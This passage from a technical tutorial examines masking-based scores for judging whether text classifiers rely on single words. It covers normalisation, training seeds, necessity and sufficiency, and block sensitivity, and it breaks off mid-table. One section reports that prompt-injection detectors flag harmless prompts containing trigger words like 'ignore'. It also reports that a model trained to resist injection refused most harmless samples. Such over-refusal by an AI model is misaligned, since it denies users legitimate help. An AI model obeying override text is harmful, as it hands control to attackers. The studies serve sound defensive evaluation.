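Masking words with the same symbol may affect two classifiers differently. Crothers and colleagues used the unknown-word symbol throughout. This symbol can appear in BERT's ordinary input because BERT's vocabulary doesn't cover every character. It doesn't appear in RoBERTa's, because Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, built the model's vocabulary from bytes, which can encode any text without unknown tokens. Yet masking changed RoBERTa's internal representations less than BERT's on the Wikipedia comments, so an unfamiliar symbol doesn't necessarily disturb a network more.

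The difference can also come from training. *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification* (2025) proposes masking random tokens during training, much as in masked fine-tuning, on the theory that this forces a classifier to rely on context instead of memorising words. If a classifier trained this way has a lower $S_k$, the training may have made it rely more on context, or it may only have learned to ignore the mask symbol. To tell which, the analyst can repeat the comparison with an operator that was not used to train either classifier, such as replacing tokens with words from other texts. If the difference disappears, familiarity with the mask symbol probably caused it.

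A direct check is to measure how masking shifts the predicted classes. Let $p_c$ be the share of intact texts that a classifier assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share of randomly masked texts. The measure of bias that Sridhar and colleagues use is

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The bias is zero if masking leaves the shares unchanged. If a classifier calls 9% of intact comments toxic but 60% of masked ones, the bias is 0.81. Comparing the joint drops of two classifiers is unreliable when their biases are very different. Masking a single word seldom changes a label, so for $S_k$ the average signed change from masking random words is more informative. An average well away from zero means that the mask symbol itself pushes predictions towards one class.

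### Random initialisation

Two classifiers with the same design and training data can still differ, because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights of the layer that outputs the classes and the order of the training texts. A number called the seed determines these choices.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* that two classifiers that behave almost identically can have different explanations if they started from different initial weights. In another test, attributions for untrained networks scored better under masking than random rankings did, so beating a random ranking does not prove that a score reflects something the classifier learned.

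Crothers and colleagues cite this work as evidence that masking scores differ dramatically between initialisations. When the explanations differ, the analyst masks different words, so $S_k$ will probably differ too, but the explanations don't show by how much.

How much the rankings change depends on what the classifier has to learn. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a model with different seeds and kept 100 that were equally accurate. In one task, every sentence had ten words and contained either "John" or "James", and the name decided the class. The copies gave almost identical explanations, with nearly all the weight on the name. When the researchers replaced "James" with a random word, only the absence of "John" marked the other class, and the average correlation between one copy's explanation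 and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7 for that class. Rankings are thus probably most repeatable for classifiers that depend on a marker word, and a comparison with a classifier without one needs more seeds.

Training with more seeds can reverse a conclusion drawn from one, as El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) found in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*. They trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict which human rights an applicant accused a state of violating, with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotypes about warmth and competence. The penalty raised macro F1 by 0.014 with one seed but lowered it by 0.014 on average over five, from 0.670 to 0.656. A second set of classifiers trained without the penalty on the same five seeds averaged 0.661, so fixing the seeds didn't remove all the variation.

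When El Kacemi and colleagues kept only the top 5% of tokens and masked the rest, the variant did show a larger average change in probability than the baseline (0.170 compared with 0.128), and this held with every seed. They also trained a control in which the penalty used the same words paired at random, and the change rose by almost as much, from 0.123 to 0.162. The extra penalty therefore increased the change, apparently whether or not it was designed to reduce stereotypes. A claim that a particular training method lowers $S_k$ needs a similar control, using a version of the method without the component thought to cause the effect.

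### Attributions that suit one classifier better

If the attribution method fails to identify influential words, $S_k$ is lower. This distorts a comparison when the method works better for one classifier than for the other.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, compared three BERT classifiers that detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. Two of them predict the class in the usual way, from a summary of the whole input, and one of these two also receives a prompt. The third, called DAPF, receives the same prompt and predicts a hidden word in a sentence about the patient's diagnosis. All three used the same training data and five seeds, and their accuracies were between 0.81 and 0.83. Masking the 20% of tokens that most supported a diagnosis of dementia, according to integrated gradients, lowered its probability by these amounts:

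| Classifier | Masking the tokens: fall in probability | Restoring the tokens: rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Usual design | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| Usual design with prompt | 0.043 | 0.079 |
| DAPF | 0.006 | −0.035 |

The small fall for DAPF is doubtful evidence that it draws on the whole transcript. In the other column, restoring words that were supposed to support a diagnosis made the diagnosis less probable, which shouldn't happen. For DAPF, only 11 of the 20 words that integrated gradients ranked as most strongly for or against dementia had the same direction under SHAP. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suggest that integrated gradients may be suited to the simpler path from text to class in the usual design. With only 48 test transcripts, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

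Differences in confidence are a less likely explanation here, since all three classifiers had a calibration error of about 0.17. But calibration error measures the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, so classifiers with the same error can still differ in confidence. A classifier that is right 80% of the time could have an error of 0.17 with an average confidence of either 97% or 63%.

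### Normalising the score

Even perfect attributions don't make AOPC comparable between classifiers. Edin and colleagues show this with the two weighted sums described earlier, whose weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other. In such a simple model, the weights are the true contributions of the inputs. Switching the inputs off in order of weight, and leaving them off, lowers the output as follows:

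| Inputs switched off | Evenly weighted model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (AOPC) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The concentrated model scores higher only because most of its output depends on one input.

Edin and colleagues correct for this by comparing each score with the lowest and highest that any order of masking could produce for the same model and text:

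$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Their algorithm has this form, although the equation printed in the paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, apparently by mistake. The lower and upper limits are 0.50 and 0.75 for the evenly weighted model, and 0.35 and 0.90 for the concentrated model. Both models reach their upper limit, so both get a normalised score of 1, as they should if the aim is to judge the attributions.

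The limits also differ greatly between real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the average upper limit was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews, so an AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model and poor for the BERT model. Normalising changed the ranking of the classifiers more than the ranking of the attribution methods. For comprehensiveness on a set of news articles, the rank correlation between the rankings before and after normalising was 0.25 for classifiers and 0.90 for attribution methods. Edin and colleagues therefore recommend normalising whenever models are compared, even models that differ only in their random seed.

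That advice suits researchers who want to judge explanations, for whom the number of inputs a model uses is a nuisance. An analyst who wants to know whether a classifier depends on single words is mainly interested in that number, and normalising removes it. $S_1$ is 0.4 for the evenly weighted model and 0.7 for the concentrated one. The effective number of inputs, $e^H$, is 3.6 for the evenly weighted model and 2.2 for the concentrated one. The normalised score is 1 for both. Edin and colleagues say that anyone interested in how few features a model uses should measure that separately, with entropy.

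Normalised AOPC is still useful as a check on the rankings. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on film reviews, but only 0.44 for a comparable RoBERTa model. Given this gap, a lower $S_k$ for RoBERTa would be weak evidence that it depends less on single words. For $S_k$, comparing the score with the occlusion maximum takes less computation. If A scores 0.12 out of a possible 0.15 and B scores 0.05 out of a possible 0.14, the ranking has captured 80% of the maximum for A but only 36% for B. The difference between the classifiers then comes mostly from the attributions.

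A milder normalisation keeps the information about concentration. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* divides comprehensiveness by the drop from blanking out the whole text. This corrects for differences in confidence and in the output for an empty text. The total drop is 1 in both weighted sums, so their scores stay at 0.75 and 0.90. The method fails when a classifier gives an empty text nearly the same probability as the original, because the divisor is then close to zero. This may happen when a toxicity classifier is given harmless comments.

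### A protocol for a fair comparison

The warning by Crothers and colleagues against ranking models by masking scores rests on masking until the label flips, which often leaves little of the text. $S_k$ hides one word at a time and so avoids the worst of this problem, but it still needs several precautions:

1. Use the same texts for both classifiers, and keep those to which both assign the same class. Loncour and colleagues made the same selection. Report how many texts it excludes, since these are probably the harder ones.
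2. Count and mask whole words. BERT and RoBERTa split words differently, so the same k in tokens can cover different amounts of text.
3. Use the same masking operator for both, and repeat the comparison with a second operator. For BERT and RoBERTa, the mask symbol is a better choice than the unknown-word symbol.
4. Train several copies of each classifier with different seeds.
5. Match the classifiers' average confidence on intact texts before computing $S_k$.
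6. Run a random-token control for each classifier and compare the excesses.
7. Mask the top-ranked words of both classifiers in both classifiers.
8. Give a confidence interval for the difference, paired by text.

Each classifier needs its own control in step 6 because one may react more strongly to any masking. Subtracting the control from the score and dividing the score by the control can rank the classifiers differently. If A scores 0.15 with a control of 0.03, and B scores 0.06 with a control of 0.01, the difference is larger for A (0.12 versus 0.05), but the ratio is larger for B (6 versus 5). Subtraction is better for $S_k$ because it preserves the size of the effect on the prediction, and a ratio becomes unstable when the control is close to zero.

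Step 7 reduces the influence of the attribution method. With k = 3, the two rankings together select between three and six words per text, and the analyst masks each of these words for both classifiers. Suppose B scores 0.05 on its own top-ranked words but 0.12 on A's. B then depends on words that its own ranking missed, and its score was low partly because the attribution method failed to find them. Step 7 still doesn't detect words that both rankings miss.

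Pairing makes the interval in step 8 narrower because some texts contain more influential words than others, whichever classifier is used. Suppose the excess has a standard deviation of 0.20 for each classifier over 400 texts, the correlation between the classifiers is 0.6, and the mean difference is 0.020. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives an interval from about −0.008 to 0.048. Taking the difference for each text first gives an interval from about 0.002 to 0.038, which excludes zero.

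This interval covers only the variation from the choice of texts. The analyst should also resample the trained copies to include the variation from training, and should report each copy's score. El Kacemi and colleagues note that with five seeds, a signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences lean in one direction, can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if the same classifier scores higher with all five. The minimum with six seeds is 0.031, so the test needs at least six seeds to reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

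## Reading a high score

If $S_k$ is high, stays high with a second masking operator, and is well above its random-token control, then single words matter to the prediction. The score doesn't show whether they should. A classifier that handles "not" correctly can score as high as one that has learned to treat a hotel's name as evidence of a complaint.

Take the negative review "Breakfast at the Plaza was not good". Hiding "not" should change a sentiment classifier's prediction, and hiding "Plaza" should not. Any masked word leads to one of four outcomes:

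| | The prediction changes | The prediction stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the word changes the correct label | Correct: the classifier used "not" | Error: the classifier ignored "not" |
| Hiding the word leaves the correct label as it was | Suspect: the classifier relied on "Plaza" | Correct: the classifier ignored "Plaza" |

A high score means that the classifier's prediction changes when a word is masked. To determine whether the correct label changes too, someone has to read the masked text and decide which label fits it.

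Masking a word sometimes leaves a text with no correct label. Deleting "not" from "Breakfast at the Plaza was not good" makes the sentence clearly positive, but if a mask symbol replaces "not", the hidden word could be "very" or "never", and a careful reader would decline to choose a label. Hiding "superb" in "The plot drags but Streep is superb" likewise removes the only praise and leaves the reviewer's opinion of Streep unclear. The classifier's confidence should fall sharply in such cases. To identify them, an analyst could take the 100 word and text pairs with the largest changes, show two people the altered texts without the predictions, and let them answer "can't tell". Those answers belong in the top row.

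The suspect cell contains different kinds of fault. A hotel's name is not evidence about one guest's breakfast, so relying on it is a shortcut. But a word can also be real evidence that gets too much weight, like "revelatory" in the negative film review that Li, Monroe and Jurafsky examined. Film ratings are harder to classify, because whether relying on them is a shortcut depends on the intended task, which a masking score can't determine. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, found that at least 12% of the reviews in the IMDB collection contain a rating such as "4 / 10". Hiding that rating doesn't change the correct label, because the rest of the review is still negative. Relying on the rating does no harm if a website only needs to sort reviews that contain one, but it is a shortcut if the goal is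 to classify opinions in texts without ratings.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Masking tests whether a word is necessary for a prediction, meaning that the prediction goes away without it. A word is sufficient if adding it to other texts produces the prediction. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, define both as probabilities:

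$$\text{necessity} = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a'}) = y' \mid c_i = a,\ f(c) = y\big)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P\big(f(c_{i \leftarrow a}) = y \mid c_i = a',\ f(c) = y'\big)$$

Here $f(c)$ is the predicted class of a text $c$ similar to the original, $a$ is the word in question at position $i$, $a'$ is some other word, $y$ is the original prediction and $y'$ is the opposite one. The arrow means that one word replaces another. Necessity starts from texts that have both the word and the prediction, and takes the word away. Sufficiency starts from texts that have neither, and puts the word in. Masking always starts from a text that contains the word, so it can only test necessity. (ERASER's sufficiency is a different measure.)

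"Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers" uses the example "I hate women". In a good hate-speech classifier, the word "women" should have fairly high necessity here, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but low sufficiency, because merely mentioning women isn't hateful.

To estimate a word's necessity and sufficiency, Balkır and colleagues blanked out random sets of words in the text, filled the gaps with a language model and ran the classifier on the results. They always blanked out the word itself when estimating necessity, and never did when estimating sufficiency. They used about 100 altered texts per word for each estimate. They had trained the language model on 130,430 harmless comments so that it would not fill the gaps with new abuse.

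Balkır and colleagues tested six BERT classifiers, trained on three datasets with labels for either hate speech or abuse in general. The test sentences came from HateCheck, a published collection of short sentences for finding weaknesses in such classifiers. They measured necessity and sufficiency on hateful sentences about women or Muslims, then counted how often each classifier flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same groups. The table shows six of the twelve combinations of classifier and group, those in which necessity was between 0.82 and 0.89.

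| Training data and labels | Group | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta, hate | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | women | 0.82 | 0.43 | 31% |
| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, abuse | women | 0.82 | 0.64 | 42% |
| Vidgen, abuse | Muslims | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

Necessity is nearly the same in every row, while the share of harmless sentences flagged ranges from 2% to 96%. Across all twelve combinations, the correlation with that share is about 0.95 for sufficiency and 0.49 for necessity. Balkır and colleagues trained each classifier only once, so small differences between rows may be due to chance, but the difference between 2% and 78% for one classifier is large.

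They also repeated the measurement with BERT's mask symbol instead of the language model's words, which is closer to how $S_k$ works. Necessity fell in all twelve cases, in one from 0.54 to 0.19, while sufficiency changed by at most 0.01. One likely reason is that a harmless replacement word adds evidence against hate, whereas a mask symbol only removes evidence for it.

High necessity can be a good sign. The classifier trained on the Vidgen data with hate labels had the highest necessity for both groups, at 0.96 and 0.97, and flagged none of the sentences that attacked objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The classifier trained on the Founta data with abuse labels had the lowest, at 0.54 and 0.65. It flagged 37% of those sentences because it reacted to angry language largely regardless of the target.

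### Masking and inserting the same words

Ebert and colleagues tested how adding and masking individual words affected a BERT classifier of toxic Wikipedia comments. They computed attribution scores for every toxic comment in the training data, kept the five highest scores from each comment, and averaged those scores by word. The ten words with the highest averages formed their main list. They inserted each word at a random position in 10,000 harmless comments, and separately masked every occurrence of the word in toxic comments. They did the same with ten words statistically associated with the toxic label, and with 13 identity terms such as "gay", "muslim" and "white".

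| Words | Change in toxicity probability when inserted | Change when masked |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average attribution | +0.41 | −0.34 |
| Strongest statistical association | +0.31 | −0.22 |
| Identity terms | +0.06 | −0.12 |

These are changes in the probability itself, so inserting one word from the main list raised it by 41 percentage points on average. The list consists of swear words and insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and a harmless comment with "idiot" inserted in the middle may no longer be harmless. The higher probability may therefore be correct, rather than a sign that the classifier relies on shortcuts. Ebert and colleagues didn't relabel the altered comments, so the averages show that the words are close to sufficient for the prediction, but not how often the prediction was wrong.

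Individual comments give clearer evidence of a fault. The classifier called "dogs pee more than they poo" toxic, and the most similar training comments with that label used "pee" in insults. The low averages for identity terms do not rule out a fault, because they cover 13 different words and the masking figure comes from only 55 occurrences. The classifier still gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a 0.85 probability of being toxic.

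### Trigger words in safety filters

Prompt injection is text meant to override a language model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore everything it was told before. Many services put a classifier in front of the model to block such text. Attacks often contain words like "ignore" and "override", but so do software manuals, so these classifiers are worth testing for reliance on such words as a shortcut.

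Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. It had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test texts, but blocked 31% of harmless prompts on security-related topics from public collections. A crude list of keywords and patterns caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test, yet flagged 23% of a larger set of harmless prompts, some of them written for the study. This suggests that vocabulary is part of the problem, although Shire and Kim note that they haven't tested this with attribution. Such a test should measure log-odds as well as probabilities, because saturation could hide the effect of a single word. In one training run, about a third of the harmless prompts received an attack probability of 0.9 or more.

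Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested the effect of trigger words directly. They ran five ready-made detectors on 113 harmless prompts with three trigger words each, then removed those words and ran the detectors again.

| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
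| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li, Yu and colleagues treat the drops in false alarms as causal evidence that the detectors react to surface patterns of words. The evidence is convincing for PromptGuard 2, which lost about 85% of its false alarms, and ProtectAI v2, which lost more than half, but not for Deepset. Deepset flagged nearly all the prompts with or without these words, so the words don't explain its false alarms.

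Comparing the same prompts with and without their trigger words is important. LakeraGuard flagged only 9.1% of a separate set of ordinary harmless prompts, 49 points below its rate on the prompts with trigger words. But removing those words lowered the rate by only 11 points, so most of the gap must come from other differences between the two sets, such as their topics, or from evidence that remains after the words are deleted.

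Not every filter has this weakness. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures how often filters raise false alarms on harmless prompts with one, two or three trigger words. Granite's rate was 1.77% with one trigger word and 10.62% with three. WildGuard's rose only from 0.88% to 2.65% (from one prompt to three), and LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms.

### High scores in altered texts

A high score can also come from a text that is unstable as a whole. The altered texts that *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* is designed to detect are evidence of this. In one example, an attacker replaces "awful" with "terrible". Masking "terrible" then shifts the model's internal representation by 0.028, twice as much as masking "awful" in the original.

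The same pattern appeared on average across 18 combinations of dataset, attack and model. Masking words chosen by gradient shifted the representation of altered texts 1.93 times as much as that of ordinary texts, and masking randomly chosen words gave a ratio of 1.88. The paper concludes that altered words are unusually sensitive to masking. The simpler reading is that nearly all the words in an altered text are more sensitive, including those the attacker left unchanged. Part of the 1.88 ratio may arise because 20 random words from a short text will often include some that the attacker changed.

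The GPS paper's explanation is that successful attacks leave a text close to the boundary between two classes, where small changes have large effects. Ordinary texts can also be close to a boundary, and their $S_k$ will then tend to be high simply because probabilities move most easily near 0.5. Before suspecting a shortcut, the analyst should therefore check how confident the original prediction was and whether masking random words in the same text moves it about as much.

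The choice of words still gives some information about the attack. In all 18 combinations, detectors that used gradient-ranked words were more accurate (76% to 97%) than detectors that used random words (61% to 94%).

### Follow-up checks

Four further checks help distinguish a word that should decide the prediction from one the classifier uses as a shortcut. The table shows the expected results for three words that can all score high under masking. The classifier handles "not" and "superb" properly, but it has learned from a run of bad reviews to treat "Plaza" as negative.

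| Check | "not" | "superb" | "Plaza" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the word into neutral text | little change | large change | large change |
| Swap in a word that keeps the label | little change | little change | large change |
| Average the effect over many texts | direction varies | nearly always positive | nearly always negative |
| Test texts that break the suspected correlation | few errors | few errors | many errors |

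**Inserting the word into neutral text** estimates sufficiency. The analyst adds it to a few hundred texts such as "The hotel has forty rooms" and averages the change in probability. Any inserted word can disturb a sentence, so this test needs a control too. A random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech, as described by Li, Yu and colleagues, is a good one. They report that such terms didn't raise the rate of false alarms, but they give no figures.

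Inserting single words misses shortcuts that need two words. Ebert and colleagues planted artificial words in film reviews so that certain pairs determined the label, while a single planted word was unrelated to it. Their BERT classifier learned the rule and classified every such review correctly. Masking either word breaks the pair, so both could score high, but inserting only one of them into a neutral text should have no effect.

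The result also depends on which texts count as neutral. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) compares two methods of training language models to resist prompt injection, using 61 harmless samples that contain trigger words. A model trained with StruQ refused 70% to 71% of them whatever the topic, including a note that begins "To ignore whitespace differences in git diff". Models trained with SecAlign refused 3% to 7% of the samples on general topics but 45% to 65% of those about security. Inserting "ignore" into a recipe would therefore reveal the problem in the StruQ model but miss most of it in the SecAlign models. Format can matter as much as topic. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2 flags 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails. In two collections of data that software tools return to AI agents, it flags 30% and 67% of the harmless outputs, though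 the flagged outputs contain no instructions. The neutral texts should therefore include the kind of text the classifier will process in use.

**Replacing a word with another that keeps the label** can distinguish reliance on "superb" from reliance on "Plaza", which insertion can't do. Replacing "superb" with "excellent" should leave the prediction almost unchanged, and so should replacing "Plaza" with another hotel's name. A swap also leaves a normal sentence, so damage from masking can't explain the result. It is better to try about ten names, since any one may have associations of its own. HateCheck's sentences allow the same comparison because they are templates with a gap for the group. The first classifier in the table above flagged 2% of the harmless sentences with "women" in the gap and 78% with "Muslims".

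Averaging by word across inputs shows whether a word has the same effect everywhere. For each word that occurs in, say, at least 20 texts, the analyst averages the signed changes in the probability of one fixed class. Masking "not" makes "not good" more positive and "not bad" more negative, so its average may be close to zero even if every change is large. A word that always shifts the probability in the same direction acts as an isolated local feature. This applies to both a sentiment word like "superb" and an irrelevant name like "Plaza", so someone still has to read the list to tell them apart.

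Grouping texts by their top-ranked words can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 film reviews that their classifier had labelled negative and sorted them into five groups by attribution scores. When they used the length of the gradient as the score, 98% of the reviews in one group contained a numerical rating, compared with 10% of the whole sample, and that group held half of all the reviews with ratings. With integrated gradients, the highest share in any group was only 13%, so an analyst relying on that method would have missed the pattern.

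A high attribution on a typical word isn't proof of a shortcut. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal states to recognise relations, such as a bridge crossing a river. Some of the evidence came from "crosses", which states the relation, and some from "bridge", which tends to accompany it. They then compared the attributions with a list of the words most typical of each relation. On average, about half of the positive attribution fell on typical words, but only 5% to 8% of the errors met their criterion for a word shortcut. That criterion was strict, requiring both a rank correlation of at least 0.30 and half of the positive attribution on typical words.

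Testing the classifier on examples that break the suspected correlation gives the most direct evidence because it measures errors. If most of the Plaza reviews in the training data are unfavourable, the analyst collects favourable reviews of the Plaza and compares the classifier's error rate on them with its error rate on favourable reviews of other hotels. Eshuijs and colleagues did this kind of test by inserting an actor's name associated with one sentiment into reviews expressing the opposite sentiment.

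The source of these texts can change the result. Shire and Kim tried to fix their detectors by also training them on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. False alarms nearly disappeared on test prompts they had written themselves, but largely remained on prompts from public collections. Texts from real use are therefore better than invented ones. If there are too few favourable reviews of the Plaza, putting its name into real favourable reviews of other hotels is a reasonable substitute.

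## Reading a low score

A low $S_k$ means that masking the top-ranked words one at a time hardly changed the prediction. A classifier that draws on the whole text should score low, but one that ignores the text scores even lower, at exactly zero. The score can also be low because the text repeats its evidence, the attribution method ranked the wrong words highest, or the analyst masked too few words to detect an effect.

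Several of these causes appeared in *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026), a study of classifiers built from language models that answer multiple-choice questions about a document. The study removed one unit of the document at a time, usually a sentence or a table row, and recorded how far the probability of the chosen answer fell. For one classifier, in 78% of 3,279 questions, the unit whose removal caused the largest fall was a passage that people had marked as evidence. A simple model, trained only to predict these falls from the classifier's attention, ranked a marked passage first in 90%. The two methods did about equally well on questions where removing one unit changed the prediction substantially, but removal did worse on the rest. In some of those, the document repeated its evidence; in others, the evidence was in passages that nobody had marked, or the classifier didn't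 rely on the document at all.

### Redundant words

Suppose a classifier looks for two keywords, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 if it is in the text and 0 if not:

$$p = \sigma\big(-2 + 4\,(a \text{ OR } b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts log-odds into a probability, and $a$ OR $b$ is 1 if the text contains at least one keyword. A second classifier uses AND instead of OR, so both keywords must be present. The table shows the results for a text that contains both.

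| Classifier | Intact | One keyword masked | Both masked | $S_2$ | $J_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.76 |
| AND | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Both classifiers depend entirely on the same two words. With OR, as in one of Edin and colleagues' artificial models, either word is enough on its own, so only $J_2$ shows the dependence.

The joint drop reveals the redundancy only if both keywords are masked together. Ranking words by occlusion makes this less likely, because masking either keyword alone has no effect. Both therefore get an attribution of zero and may rank below words that affect the classifier only slightly. If only $a$ reaches the top k, $b$ keeps the probability at 0.88 and $J_k$ is also zero.

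*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) gives two examples from a classifier that sorts Portuguese requests to a virtual assistant. The classifier recognised a question about the time difference between California and New York with a probability of 0.997, and deleting the word "horária" ("time") removed nearly all of that probability. It assigned a request for notifications about calendar events to a calendar category with a probability of 0.9999, and no single deletion changed the decision. The two probabilities are almost the same, so an analyst can't tell from a high probability whether a prediction depends on one word.

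Brom and Weigang attribute the calendar result to redundancy, which is plausible because several words in the request suggest a calendar. But the probability also stayed close to its original value as they deleted more and more words. The classifier may default to the calendar category when the input contains little information.

### Many small cues

A classifier can also react weakly to each word because it adds up many small pieces of evidence. Suppose it counts the positive words in a review, gives each a weight of 0.5 and converts the total into a probability. A review with ten positive words has a total of 5. The probability falls as follows:

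| Positive words masked | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| None | 0.993 |
| One | 0.989 |
| Five | 0.924 |
| All ten | 0.500 |

$S_{10}$ is 0.004, while $J_{10}$ is 0.493. Saturation explains part of the low score. In a review with only two positive words, masking one lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.622. This change is 25 times as large as $S_{10}$, although each word has the same weight as before.

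The low score correctly reflects that the prediction draws on ten words, but this classifier ignores word order. It gives "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same probability. A classifier that accounts for the negation in "not good" will often score higher, because masking "not" reverses the meaning.

A classifier can use the whole text by drawing evidence from many words or by taking account of how the words fit together. A low $S_k$ is some evidence that many words contribute, but not that the classifier combines them correctly.

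### Sensitivity and block sensitivity

The difference between masking single words and masking groups has a counterpart in the theory of Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are each on or off. The *sensitivity* of such a function at a given input is the number of values that change the output when switched alone. Its *block sensitivity* is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of values that each change the output when the whole group is switched. With both keywords present, AND has a sensitivity and a block sensitivity of 2. OR has a sensitivity of 0 but a block sensitivity of 1, because switching off both keywords changes the output.

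The gap can be much wider in larger functions. Virza (2010), in *Sensitivity versus block sensitivity of Boolean functions*, constructs a function with nine inputs, split into three sections of three. The output is on if at least one section has only its first two values on, or only its third. When all nine inputs are off, three single values can switch the output on, one in each section. The first two values of each section can also do so as a pair, which brings the total to six groups. In the version with 121 inputs, 11 single values and 66 groups can switch the output on.

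Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, adapt these ideas to text. They measure how much a classifier's output $f$, on a scale from −1 to 1, varies when a language model rewrites a set of positions $P$ in the text $x$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$s(f,x,P) = \operatorname{Var}\big(f(X) \mid X \text{ agrees with } x \text{ outside } P\big)$$

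Adding up $s(f,x,\{i\})$ over every single position $i$ gives the sensitivity. Block sensitivity is the largest total that any division of the text into separate groups can produce:

$$bs(f,x) = \max_{P_1,\dots,P_r} \sum_{j=1}^{r} s(f,x,P_j)$$

It can never be lower than the sensitivity, since one possible division puts each word in a group of its own.

In the example "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the language model kept replacing a single adjective with other positive words, such as "brilliant" and "charming", because the neighbouring adjectives suggested praise. The estimated sensitivity for that word was therefore 0. Rewriting a longer passage could reverse the sentiment, as in "a farce of ideas squanders this movie", and the original sentence had a block sensitivity of 0.93. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" had a block sensitivity of 1.88, with three separate places where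 a rewrite could flip the label.

### Why averaging gives low scores

Hahn and colleagues also prove that a large family of simple classifiers can't have high block sensitivity. These classifiers compute a set of numbers from each run of $w$ adjacent words, average them over the text and convert the average into an output:

$$f(x) = h\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i(x_i,\dots,x_{i+w})\right)$$

Here $n$ is the length of the text, $C$ is the maximum size of each term $f_i$, and $L$ limits how steeply the output can change with the average. For a classifier that averages word embeddings, $w = 1$. Proposition 1 states that, whatever the length of the text,

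$$bs(f,x) \le 2L^2C^2w^2$$

The proof also gives a limit for single words. One word appears in at most $w$ terms of the average. Replacing it changes each of these terms by at most $2C$, so the average changes by at most $2Cw/n$ and the output by at most $2LCw/n$. The variance of the output is half the mean squared difference between two random rewrites, which gives

$$s(f,x,\{i\}) \le \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2LCw}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{2L^2C^2w^2}{n^2}$$

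Adding this up over all $n$ words gives an upper bound of $2L^2C^2w^2/n$, which shrinks as the text gets longer. With $L = C = w = 1$, the upper bound on the summed single-word sensitivity is 0.1 for a text of 20 words and 0.01 for a text of 200. The upper bound on block sensitivity is 2 for both texts, because a group of words can be as large as the whole text.

A low score on long texts may therefore only show that the classifier averages over words. The limit doesn't apply in the same way to the classifier that counts positive words, because that classifier adds up its weights. Writing the sum as an average would mean multiplying each weight by $n$, so $C$ would grow with the length of the text and cancel the shrinkage. The counting classifier's low score in the ten-word review comes from saturation and the small weight of each word.

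This theory is about words that a language model rewrites, whereas $S_k$ masks them, so the sizes of the two scores can't be compared. The limit of $2LCw/n$ on a single change still holds for a mask symbol if the terms that contain the symbol are no larger than $C$. The limit doesn't cover deletion, which changes the length of the text and the position of later words.

### The wrong words

$S_k$ is also low when the attribution method misses the influential words. The dementia study by Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde probably contains an example. They masked the tokens that most supported a diagnosis of dementia and, in a separate test, those with the largest attributions in either direction. The table shows the average fall in the probability of dementia when they masked each of three shares of the tokens. A negative number means the probability rose.

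| Classifier | Tokens ranked by | 5% masked | 20% masked | 50% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
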